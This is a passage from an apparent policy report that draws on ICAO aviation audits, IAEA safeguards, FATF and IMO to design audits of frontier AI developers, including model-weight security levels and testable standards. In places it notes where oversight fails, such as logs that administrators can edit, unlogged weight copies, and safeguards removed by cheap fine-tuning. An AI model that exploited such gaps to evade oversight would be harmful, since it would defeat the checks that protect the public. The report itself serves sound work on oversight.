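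The burden of proof falls on the state. If auditors can't obtain enough evidence of compliance, they issue a finding and mark the audit question as not satisfactory. A state that has lost its inspection records therefore scores no better on that question than one that never did the inspections. Under the same rule, an AI developer that couldn't produce the approval forms for a sample of copies of its model weights would fail that check, even if managers had approved every copy.

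The score counts every question equally, so a country could score 90% and still have a dangerous gap. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, those with a significant effect on operational safety, and has a faster procedure for urgent faults.

### A security audit from start to finish

Each June, ICAO tells states which of them it plans to audit the following year. It then officially notifies each state of its audit dates four to six months ahead. The state must sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out the terms of the audit, if it has not already done so. It also completes a questionnaire about its aviation security activities, fills in checklists on its compliance with the standards, and sends copies of relevant documents. The auditors use this information to plan their work.

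With four months' notice, an airport can mend a fence and retrain its screeners, so the auditors may see it in better condition than usual. Other faults are harder to hide. For example, a government with no qualified security inspectors is unlikely to recruit and train a full team before the auditors arrive.

In an on-site audit, the team visits one or more airports, gathers evidence and tells the state how the audit is going. The audit ends with a detailed debriefing, where the team gives the state any preliminary findings and recommendations. ICAO can also audit a state from its documents alone, as it did in 13 of the 84 security audits from 2022 to 2024.

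ICAO sends the state a confidential report within 60 calendar days of the end of the audit. The state then has 60 days from receiving it to submit a corrective action plan, which commits the state to fixing what the audit found. The state also fills in a feedback form on the auditors' work.

The audit is mandatory for every member state, but ICAO has no power to impose corrections. The first of the security programme's nine principles is sovereignty, under which ICAO respects each state's authority to decide how to correct its deficiencies.

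### The faster procedure for urgent faults

Up to four months can pass between the debriefing and the corrective action plan, which is too long if passengers are boarding with unscreened bags. In 2010, ICAO's governing Council approved a faster procedure for a "significant security concern". ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* defines this as a state allowing aviation activities to continue without effectively implementing the minimum requirements for a critical control, creating an immediate security risk. Critical controls include passenger and baggage screening, cargo security, and access control for restricted parts of an airport.

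The auditors tell the state about a possible concern during the audit. An ICAO validation committee then decides whether to confirm it. If the committee confirms it, the state receives written notice within 15 calendar days of the debriefing and has at most 15 more days to fix the fault or reduce the risk. If the state misses that deadline, ICAO tells all member states that the state has an unresolved concern, but gives no details.

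For example, suppose auditors find that airport staff can drive vans into a restricted area without a search, and hold the debriefing on 1 March. The written notice must arrive by 16 March, so the state must act by 31 March at the latest. The ordinary audit report would not be due until 30 April, and the corrective action plan could arrive as late as 29 June.

The threat of disclosure seems to work in many cases. ICAO (2025), in a report to its Assembly of member states, counted 17 preliminary concerns between 2022 and 2024 that states dealt with before disclosure. But some may simply have been easy to fix, such as an unguarded gate where the airport could post a guard the same day.

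Disclosure has been less effective in the harder cases. ICAO identified ten significant security concerns from 2022 to 2024, and states resolved four. At the end of 2024, 24 remained unresolved, in 11 states. Since only ten were identified in that period, at least 14 of the 24 must predate 2022. The procedure includes no further penalty once a state has missed the 15-day deadline and the other governments know.

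### Who may see the results

A security audit report may describe exactly where an airport is easy to attack. ICAO therefore keeps the report under strict physical controls and, as ICAO's *Confidentiality* explains, releases it only to the audited state. Within ICAO, only staff who need to see the report have access to it.

Other governments have a legitimate interest in the results, because their citizens and aircraft use the audited state's airports. ICAO's Assembly asked for a compromise that would alert them to unresolved problems without making sensitive information public. Each government can now see two charts about every audited state on a secure website. One shows how far the state has implemented the critical elements of security oversight, and the other indicates its compliance with Annex 17, which contains ICAO's security standards. The website also shows whether the state has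 an unresolved significant security concern.

Safety results are much more open, since knowing that a country has too few airworthiness inspectors is of little use to an attacker. Anyone can look up a state's score in each technical area through ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. If ICAO identifies a significant safety concern, the counterpart of a significant security concern, it gives all member states the full technical details and publicly names the country. An ICAO document lists Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe as having unresolved safety concerns at the end of 2024, but doesn't name any of the 11 states with unresolved security concerns.

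This openness took time. In March 2006, the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to publish safety results but disagreed about how much to publish, so they let each state choose between its final report and a one-page chart that rated each critical element from 1 to 10. Wayne Rosenkrans reported in AeroSafety World (2008), the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that 15 states had published the report or were about to, while 61 had published or agreed to publish only the chart.

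The published reports averaged 152 pages and described problems that the chart left out, such as understaffed authorities and fines too low to deter anyone. Cameroon, Gambia and Greece had released full summary reports in the previous round of audits but released only the chart in this one. An Illinois developer will have a similar choice about how much to disclose when it redacts its auditor's report.

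### What the security audits found from 2022 to 2024

ICAO carried out 114 security programme activities in the three years, including the 84 audits, seven missions to check whether states had dealt with significant security concerns, and seminars and training for auditors. At the end of 2024, the average indicator of compliance with the security standards was 70.65%. ICAO changed its method of calculation during the period, so nobody can tell from this figure whether compliance has improved.

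ICAO's separate measure of oversight systems averaged 72.01%. Of 188 audited states, 87 scored above 75%, the level ICAO wants 65% of states to reach by 2027. The weakest element, at 55.60%, was quality control, which covers the state's own checks on whether airports and airlines follow its security rules.

Many of the faults were basic. About 48% of audited states had not ensured that everyone who screens passengers or baggage is certified. In 39%, a lack of qualified inspectors with enough legal authority significantly hindered effective oversight. At airports, auditors often found weak screening of people other than passengers who enter restricted areas. AI developers have a similar problem with employees and contractors, who may be able to reach model weights that outsiders cannot.

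### States that put off their audits

States asked to postpone about 30% of security audits in this period, and ICAO postponed 34 security activities at their request. Many requests came very late. A replacement state needs months to prepare, so ICAO often could not find one in time and had to cancel. The postponements reduced the number of audits ICAO carried out and disrupted its efforts to visit the riskiest states first.

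A government may postpone an audit because it is short of staff or in the middle of a crisis, so a postponement is not evidence that a state has something to hide. The safety programme's activity plan records the reasons for postponements, but only member states can read it, so outsiders can't check whether states that expect a bad result postpone more often.

The safety programme has stricter rules on postponements and had only ten in the same three years. A state should request a postponement at least 120 days before the audit. If it asks later without exceptional circumstances, ICAO invites it to pay the costs that can't be recovered. ICAO can also respond to a postponement with a mandatory information request, a formal demand for documents. A state that doesn't answer completely and on time may receive a finding or even a significant safety concern. ICAO issued four such requests between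 2022 and 2024, and all four ended satisfactorily.

ICAO has started to give states more notice of security audits, and in 2025 it asked the Assembly to urge states not to postpone them without a compelling reason. Evidently, an auditee can have considerable control over when a mandatory audit happens. The Illinois law could have the same problem, because it sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

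### Whether the audits make flying safer

ICAO analysed the safety programme's effect for its 25th anniversary. It applied the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic to estimate how many fatal accidents there would have been at that rate. The estimated number rises with traffic, while the actual number fell steadily after the programme began.

To illustrate the calculation with an invented rate, if the lowest rate before 1999 had been one fatal accident per million flights, the same rate would have meant 38 fatal accidents over the 38 million flights of 2025, compared with the four that ICAO counted.

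Using the lowest rate is cautious, because the average rate would have produced a larger gap. But the projection assumes that without the audits, the accident rate would never have fallen below its pre-1999 low. Aircraft, warning systems and pilot training could all have improved anyway. ICAO credits the fall to several efforts, including the audits. Brundage and colleagues attribute the safety of scheduled flights in developed countries to many overlapping protections, including flight tests, compulsory accident reporting and government-funded research.

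The analysis therefore shows that flying became much safer after 1999, but not how much of the improvement, if any, came from the audits. It has no comparison group. Because ICAO audited states in different years, a better test would compare the accident rates of newly audited states with those of states still waiting, though accidents are so rare that the answer might still be unclear. ICAO's paper has no equivalent analysis for the security programme, and outside researchers can't easily do one because the scores are confidential.

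If audits prevent accidents, they presumably do so by improving oversight. One can therefore also ask whether states with better oversight have fewer accidents, and whether audits improve oversight.

There is reasonable evidence on the first point. In 2007, ICAO compared accident rates with the results of 53 safety audits, testing each critical element separately. ICAO's *Current Status of Implementation of the Safety Critical Elements* (2008) reports how strongly each element was related to accident rates. The table shows these results alongside the average scores of 159 states in 2014 and 2024.

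| Critical element | Link with accident rates (2007 analysis) | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | Weak | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Operating regulations | Medium | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| State authority and its functions | Very strong | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | Medium | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools | Medium | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | Very strong | 69.4% | 74.0% |
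| Surveillance | Very strong | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolution of safety problems | Very strong | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Having a good aviation law was only weakly related to accident rates, whereas all three elements that measure what a state does in practice were very strongly related to them. This suggests that an AI auditor should spend less time on the wording of a safety framework than on checking whether anyone acts when a test goes badly. But 53 states is a small sample, and the analysis did not separate the effect of oversight from that of wealth. A poor country may have both a weak aviation authority and older aircraft.

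*International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, an independent master's thesis (Spence, 2013), found that states with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their commercial aviation. A journal article with the same title (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a statistical method suited to counts of rare events. It also found a relationship between compliance and fatalities, but fatality rates were associated with a state's GDP and population as well.

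*Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) studied airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found that those based in countries with stricter regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure had better safety records. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an analysis by IATA, the airlines' trade association, in which deficient government oversight contributed to 33% of commercial accidents over five years.

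All these studies depend on imperfect data. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) notes that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, partly because some states lack the capacity to investigate. The causes of accidents are therefore probably least well documented where oversight is weakest. Deaths are easier to count but vary widely from year to year. In 2025 fatal accidents fell from ten to four, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people.

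The evidence that audits improve oversight is weaker. Over ten years of repeat safety audits, 50 scores rose by an average of about 21 points and 39 fell by an average of about 15. ICAO sees this as a sign that the programme has a positive effect, but nearly half the scores fell, and the states that improved might have done so without an audit.

The more recent results are less encouraging. In audits from 2022 to 2024, 25 scores rose by an average of 11.16 points and 17 fell by an average of 16.98, so scores fell by about 0.2 points on average. The world average still rose over the decade, perhaps partly because ICAO also raises scores after missions that check only whether a state has corrected its earlier faults.

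States also improved most on the elements that are easiest to satisfy with documents. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 9.6 points for the five elements that a state must set up, and by 3.7 points for the three that measure what it does in practice. The score for resolving safety problems, one of those three, rose by only two points.

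## Other international inspection models and how far they fit AI companies

International bodies check what governments do about nuclear material, money laundering and shipping, as they do in aviation. People who want international oversight of AI borrow from all of these programmes, which differ in what inspectors are allowed to do and in what happens to a country that fails.

| Programme | What it checks | Legal basis | Access | If a country fails |
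|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | A binding agreement between the country and the agency | Inspections, samples, cameras and seals | The agency can refer the case to the UN Security Council |
| Nuclear security missions (IPPAS) | Protection of nuclear and radioactive material against theft and sabotage | The country's own request | Whatever the country asks the team to review | No penalty |
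| Financial Action Task Force evaluations | Laws against money laundering, and whether they work | Political commitment, without a treaty | Documents, and visits by assessors from other countries | Public listing |
| Maritime audits | Whether a government carries out the shipping conventions | Amendments to those conventions | The country's maritime authorities and their records | Other countries may detain its ships or turn them away |

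### Nuclear safeguards and the counting of material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its authority to do so comes from Article III.A.5 of its Statute, according to a document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Each country's obligations come from its own safeguards agreement with the agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude one.

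The method resembles bookkeeping. A country measures and declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. If a plant starts the month with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 65 kg, the country has to explain the missing 25 kg. According to an IAEA report on Iran (2025), the agency aims to detect within a month the loss of a "significant quantity" of such uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

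*Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the American nonprofit NTI, describes the kinds of access that IAEA inspectors have. In routine inspections, they check a country's declarations. They also visit plants to compare the actual buildings with their declared designs. If the IAEA considers a country's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection. Most countries have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activity.

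In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 facilities and other sites, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the agency's annual statement. Between visits, the agency uses cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

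The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries and reached conclusions of varying strength about 179 of them. For 75 countries, it found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 63, it could say this only of the material they had declared, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. AI auditors will need to make the same distinction, because a log of weight copies can look clean even if someone made a copy without logging it.

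The agency can refer a violation to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Iran shows how little this can achieve once inspectors have left. Earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in effect by November 2025, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board. The director general of the IAEA (2026) told the board that the agency stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and by June had resumed it only at the Bushehr power station.

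The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the same meeting, blamed Iran for preventing inspections. It noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it could not verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* reports that in November Iran declined even to discuss resuming inspections, citing the security situation after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The earlier accounting still has some value, because other governments know from it how much uranium is in question.

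### Nuclear security missions are voluntary

Preventing theft is a separate task, on which the agency only advises. Its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends foreign experts to review how a country guards its nuclear and radioactive material. The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) explains that a country must ask for a mission and can choose among five modules, one of which covers computer security. The work is confidential, and the experts return to check progress only if the country invites them.

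More than 60 countries have hosted a mission since 1996. According to the IAEA, 60 of the first 100 missions went to Europe and 11 to Africa, with the 100th taking place in 2023. Only 22 of the 100 were follow-ups, so in most cases no second team checked whether the country had acted on the advice.

Protecting model weights has more in common with the IAEA's security reviews than with its counting of uranium. But the IAEA has never made those reviews compulsory, so it is a poor precedent for compulsory security audits of AI companies, and ICAO's security audits are a better one.

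### Money laundering: separate scores for law and practice

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 governments, sets 40 recommendations for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. In its mutual evaluations, assessors from other countries judge whether a country has the laws and institutions that the recommendations call for. They separately judge whether these work in practice, using 11 outcomes. A country that bans money laundering but never prosecutes anyone for it could therefore do well on the first assessment and badly on the second.

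ICAO's overall score combines a state's rules with their effects, so a state can raise it mainly by writing documents. An FATF-style evaluation of AI regulation would score the two separately. Illinois could receive a score for its audit law now, but not for the law's effects until some years after the first audits in 2028.

Countries with weak measures may end up on FATF's public "grey" or "black" list. Foreign banks then tend to treat their business as riskier, which can hurt poorer countries in particular. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76% of countries complied with the 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. That is a large improvement in law, but the paper adds that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to assess, so nobody can say with confidence how much it has fallen.

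### Maritime audits rely on other countries' ports

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which must make sure the ship is safe. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits how its more than 170 member states carry out this and other duties. The audits became mandatory in 2016. IMO's 2013 framework for them allowed up to seven years between audits of the same country.

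The IMO has no enforcement powers. According to Trager and colleagues, its findings matter because other governments act on them. Ports can detain ships from a non-compliant country or refuse them entry. Ships that have called at that country's ports may also face costly inspections and delays elsewhere. Shipowners therefore have a commercial reason to want their government to pass.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

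Trager and colleagues propose applying this design to AI. Governments would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and certify countries that met them. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Its own regulator would deal with the companies.

Trade would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and they could stop exporting advanced chips to that country. Aviation already has a version of this, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration checks for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar the airlines of a country that does not.

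In the strictest version of the proposal, a country could be certified only if it had written these trade restrictions into its own law. Most international agreements depend on some government being willing to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under the strict version, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. They also accept that the strict version might collapse if a major market left.

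A port can detain a ship, but software can cross a border without anyone seeing it. Nor can a customs officer tell which AI model helped design a car or write its brake software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that export controls would have to evolve.

They also sketch possible rules for a certified country. Regulators would license the training of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them and the larger data centres. Data centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. The regulator would then have a source of information other than the developer, unless the developer owned the data centre.

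Other proposals combine the same precedents differently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization modelled on ICAO, the IAEA and FATF. It would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) goes further and proposes a treaty that would mandate audits above a compute threshold, covering models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if the risk was unacceptable.

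*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls for an institution with a role similar to the IAEA's, but relying on the chips themselves. Secure hardware would produce evidence of what a chip had been used for, which Gomes calls attestation.

### States and companies

ICAO, FATF and IMO audit governments, while the Illinois law applies to companies. Companies are easier to penalize, because a government can fine or shut down a company within its borders, whereas ICAO can do neither to a state. But a developer that disliked Illinois-style audits could train its next model in a country without them. Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries partly to stop governments from competing to offer the weakest rules.

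A larger flaw in the nuclear precedent is that the IAEA applies safeguards in the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. Copying this arrangement for AI would put the strictest inspections on countries without frontier developers and the lightest on the United States and China.

The five nuclear powers accepted a strong agency because they all wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues see no such common interest in AI, where each power may treat inspection as a chance to learn about its rivals' companies. The FATF and IMO models fit AI better in this respect, since their most powerful members undergo the same evaluations as the rest.

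### Standards that go out of date

AI standards go out of date faster than methods for measuring uranium, which change little from one decade to the next. Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping up as a main challenge for their proposed organisation. For example, the compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected from treaty proposals range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, all below the 10^26 in the Illinois law. One proposal would have prohibited any training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a level at which European law now only imposes extra duties.

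Thresholds can also become too high, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a capable model needs. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty body is unlikely to manage that if all its members must negotiate each revision.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends building certificates around governance criteria of lasting value and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. A requirement for two managers to approve every copy of model weights would stay useful for many generations of models, while a test for whether a model can help to make a biological weapon might be out of date within one.

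This reply works well for security and internal controls, but lasting criteria can be the easiest to satisfy on paper. Cihon and colleagues give the example of ethics training for developers, which a company could document perfectly without becoming any safer. Tests of models would still need constant revision, and Scholefield and colleagues stress that even good tests cannot currently certify that a model is safe.

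### Uranium and software

Material accounting works for uranium because a theft of 25 kg leaves the plant 25 kg short. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so an inspector who counted files would find nothing missing. The closest thing to an inventory of weights is a record of who has had access to them, and someone with enough control over the computers could alter that record.

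Defenders of the nuclear analogy answer that chips are physical and can be counted. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of specialised AI chips, each with a unique number. If inspectors knew where the chips were, they could at least ask about a large cluster that no developer had declared.

A registry would have gaps. Gomes describes a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it computed, which is why attestation has been proposed. But attestation depends on new hardware, and many older chips that lack it would remain in use.

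Counting chips also helps little once anyone can download a model's weights. By 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and people can run smaller versions of some on ordinary computers. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No inspector could detect so little computing in a data centre's records. Safeguards on chips are therefore better suited to detecting large training runs than to controlling what happens to a finished model.

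### A handful of auditees

ICAO can compare a country with more than 180 others, but only a few companies train frontier AI models. With so few, an average means little, and statistics don't stay anonymous. ICAO could report that many states were seriously short of qualified inspectors without embarrassing any particular government. If a regulator announced that one of six developers had let administrators edit its security logs, journalists would soon ask all six which one it was.

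Having few developers to audit also makes frequent visits practical. At the recent pace of ICAO's security audits, each member state would wait about seven years between audits. An auditor with six developers could visit each one every year, as Illinois will require, and learn their systems well enough to notice changes.

The small number is a bigger problem for trade sanctions, because the threat of exclusion is weakest against the countries whose certification matters most. Certified countries could easily refuse AI products from a small country that had failed, but refusing them from the United States would mean giving up many of the world's most capable models.

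Trager and colleagues reply that leading countries would have other reasons to join. Their companies would face the same rules abroad as at home, and foreign rivals could not gain an advantage by cutting corners on safety. A small group of countries could also start the scheme and admit others later. But a government that believes it is winning a race may not value these benefits enough to join.

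### Auditees with more money than the auditor

International inspectors often have little money. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department spoke of "limited resources" when presenting the results for 2025, according to El Balad. Many of the countries that ICAO and the IAEA visit have even less, and they benefit from cooperating because the inspectors bring advice and training. A frontier developer whose experts are better paid than those of any inspectorate does not need this help.

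FATF and IMO evaluate the United States and Japan, which are far richer than either organisation. Banks and shipping lines are rich too. Neither body has to match the companies' resources, because national supervisors deal with them and have legal powers that an international secretariat lacks, such as revoking the licence of a bank that refuses to open its books.

A supervisor needs skilled staff as well as legal power. Bank supervisors can recruit from a large profession of accountants and former bankers, but AI regulators have no such pool. A national AI regulator could compel a developer to hand over its test results and still have no one able to judge them.

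### Two layers of audit

Many of these replies lead to the same arrangement, in which an international body audits national regulators and the regulators audit companies. For the rule about copying weights, a national inspector would check the developer's log. The international auditor would ask how many developers the regulator had inspected, whether its inspectors were qualified, and what it did when approvals were missing. The auditor could also accompany one inspection, as ICAO's teams visit airports to judge the state's oversight.

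The main attraction of the two-layer design is that it protects secrets. Trager and colleagues think technical secrets would probably leak to other countries if an international body examined the most advanced companies directly. They note that some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain such secrets. With two layers, the national regulator serves as a "firewall", and the international auditor doesn't need to see the weights or the research behind them.

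Some secrets would still have to pass through the firewall. To set a sensible compute threshold, for instance, the international body would need to know how efficient the best training methods had become. Trager and colleagues suggest that the body could accept a government's recommended standard without the technical explanation, as the IAEA accepts intelligence without learning the source. They concede that other governments might find a recommendation without an explanation less convincing.

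A chain of audits is also only as reliable as the national regulator in the middle. A government that regards its leading developer as a national asset may inspect it leniently, and the international auditor would see mostly the regulator's own files. In shipping, port officials can guard against this by boarding foreign ships to inspect them. A foreign AI regulator can query a model over the internet, but it cannot inspect the servers that hold the weights. Trager and colleagues would let countries run their own checks on companies abroad, as a condition of trade if necessary, but they warn that this would be controversial and might undermine the common certificate.

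The design also assumes that there are regulators to audit. Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that countries with advanced AI would probably license developers or do something close to it in the coming years. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, and the Illinois agency has no right to see the unredacted report of the audit that state law requires. If an international team applied ICAO's rule that missing evidence counts against the auditee, the agency would struggle to show that it knew what the developer's auditors had found.

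## Writing a standard that an auditor can test

Under Illinois law, each developer decides how strict its safety framework is. Suppose one company requires two managers to approve every copy of its model weights, and an auditor finds that three of last year's 400 copies had only one approval. A second company requires a manager to read the list of copies once a year, and the manager did. The second company gets the cleaner report, although the first protects its weights better.

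### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

Developers can also change their frameworks between audits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version in less than five months. An auditor covering that period would have to judge each decision by the version in force when it was made.

The first of those versions, in February, changed what the company promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace, so it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Security strong enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers appears only among the recommendations,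 so an auditor checking compliance couldn't fault Anthropic for lacking it.

Under those recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company itself decides what counts as a good argument. Anthropic agrees that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

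Other developers have moved in the same direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade in the institute's ranking. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. A company can't improve such a grade by lowering its own targets, because outsiders decide what good practice is.

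### Four kinds of standard

The table compares a developer's own framework with three alternatives, using the rule about copying weights.

| Kind of standard | What it might require | Main difficulty for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | Whatever the developer has written | A weak rule is easy to pass |
| General management or security standard | A process for assessing the risk of theft and controlling access | The company chooses many of the details |
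| Prescribed controls | Two approvals before every copy, and a log | The controls may not suit every company and can go out of date |
| Required outcome | A criminal group cannot steal the weights | Nobody can test this directly |

Many companies already pay for outside checks against general standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company sets policies, assesses risks and corrects problems. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on whether controls that the company designed itself meet broad criteria for security and related matters. Both can show that a company is well organised, but neither specifies how hard a frontier model's weights must be to steal.

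NIST, the American government's standards agency, is adapting its large catalogue of security controls to AI systems. These adaptations, called overlays, are detailed, but NIST lets organisations use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. A company therefore can't fail them unless a law or contract makes particular controls compulsory. A draft outline from NIST (2026), for organisations that use predictive AI, also assumes that a security failure would have a "moderate" impact. NIST's higher category, for severe or catastrophic harm, would better suit the theft of a frontier model.

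*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares prescribed controls with required outcomes, using American security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards. The payment card industry prescribes detailed controls, which works because shops, banks and payment processors handle similar data. The rules for chemical plants instead set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each plant decide how to meet them.

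The chemical rules also applied to sites that were not chemical plants, such as a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus. A compulsory perimeter fence would make no sense there and good locks would be enough, but somebody has to judge whether the locks are good. Mitch and colleagues warn that flexible rules can let companies spend too little on security unless a regulator reviews their plans, and that two reviewers may disagree about what is sufficient. Several of the regimes therefore combine fixed controls with required outcomes.

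### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights also combines the two. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop, and listed the minimum measures it thought each level would need. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
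|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Monitoring of weight copies across the company's network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
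| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and interviewed experts to estimate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally placed the defence against a method at the lowest security level where that method scored above 1. For example, if a kind of eavesdropping scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates and 3 for leading state hackers, the defence against it would belong in SL4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for attackers weaker than SL4's.

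An auditor could check many of the listed measures, but RAND warned that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A company that had implemented everything on the SL4 list could therefore still be unsafe against the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

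### Which levels developers have reached

The public evidence consists mostly of estimates. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from mid-2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with some measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, but through its network rather than through hardware, as SL4 requires.

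*Security*, an undated talk by the lead writer of a draft SL5 standard, gave a lower estimate. Most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and the most advanced might be starting on SL4. In 2026 RAND extended its scale to the research ideas behind a model. It thought most frontier developers might already have the measures at the lower levels, but none of these estimates comes from an audit.

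*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, found that 11 company frameworks covered model weight security. Their security targets vary in precision. Google DeepMind has recommended protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities even during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* found the details vague or missing.

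Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had adopted a stricter internal security standard. Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. The company says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but an auditor would first need to know which attackers "most" includes and how much protection "highly" requires.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for a major hardening of the company's systems. By then, the company aims to have completed "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. To test this, an auditor would need the list and a number in place of "a strong majority". Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, and it recommends roughly SL4 for any developer with such models. The capability could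 therefore arrive months before the hardening is finished.

SL5 is further away. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of such a network to see how much it would slow staff, though the work did not focus on the matching physical security. Anthropic also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

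### Turning a sentence into a requirement

Many frameworks could contain the sentence "Only authorised staff can copy model weights." An auditor can't test it as written because it doesn't specify whether contractors and AI agents count as staff, or whether a compressed version of a model counts as its weights. It also doesn't limit who can be authorised, so a company could comply by authorising everybody.

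The word "copy" is the hardest to define. During training, software repeatedly saves the weights and moves them between servers, so no manager could approve each transfer. A workable rule would therefore apply only when weights leave a defined group of protected systems. The table gives one possible version, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The developer keeps all weights of its frontier models, including unfinished, fine-tuned and compressed versions, on a listed group of protected systems. No person, program or AI agent can copy them elsewhere until two approvers from different departments have approved that copy. No more than 40 accounts have permission to make one. |
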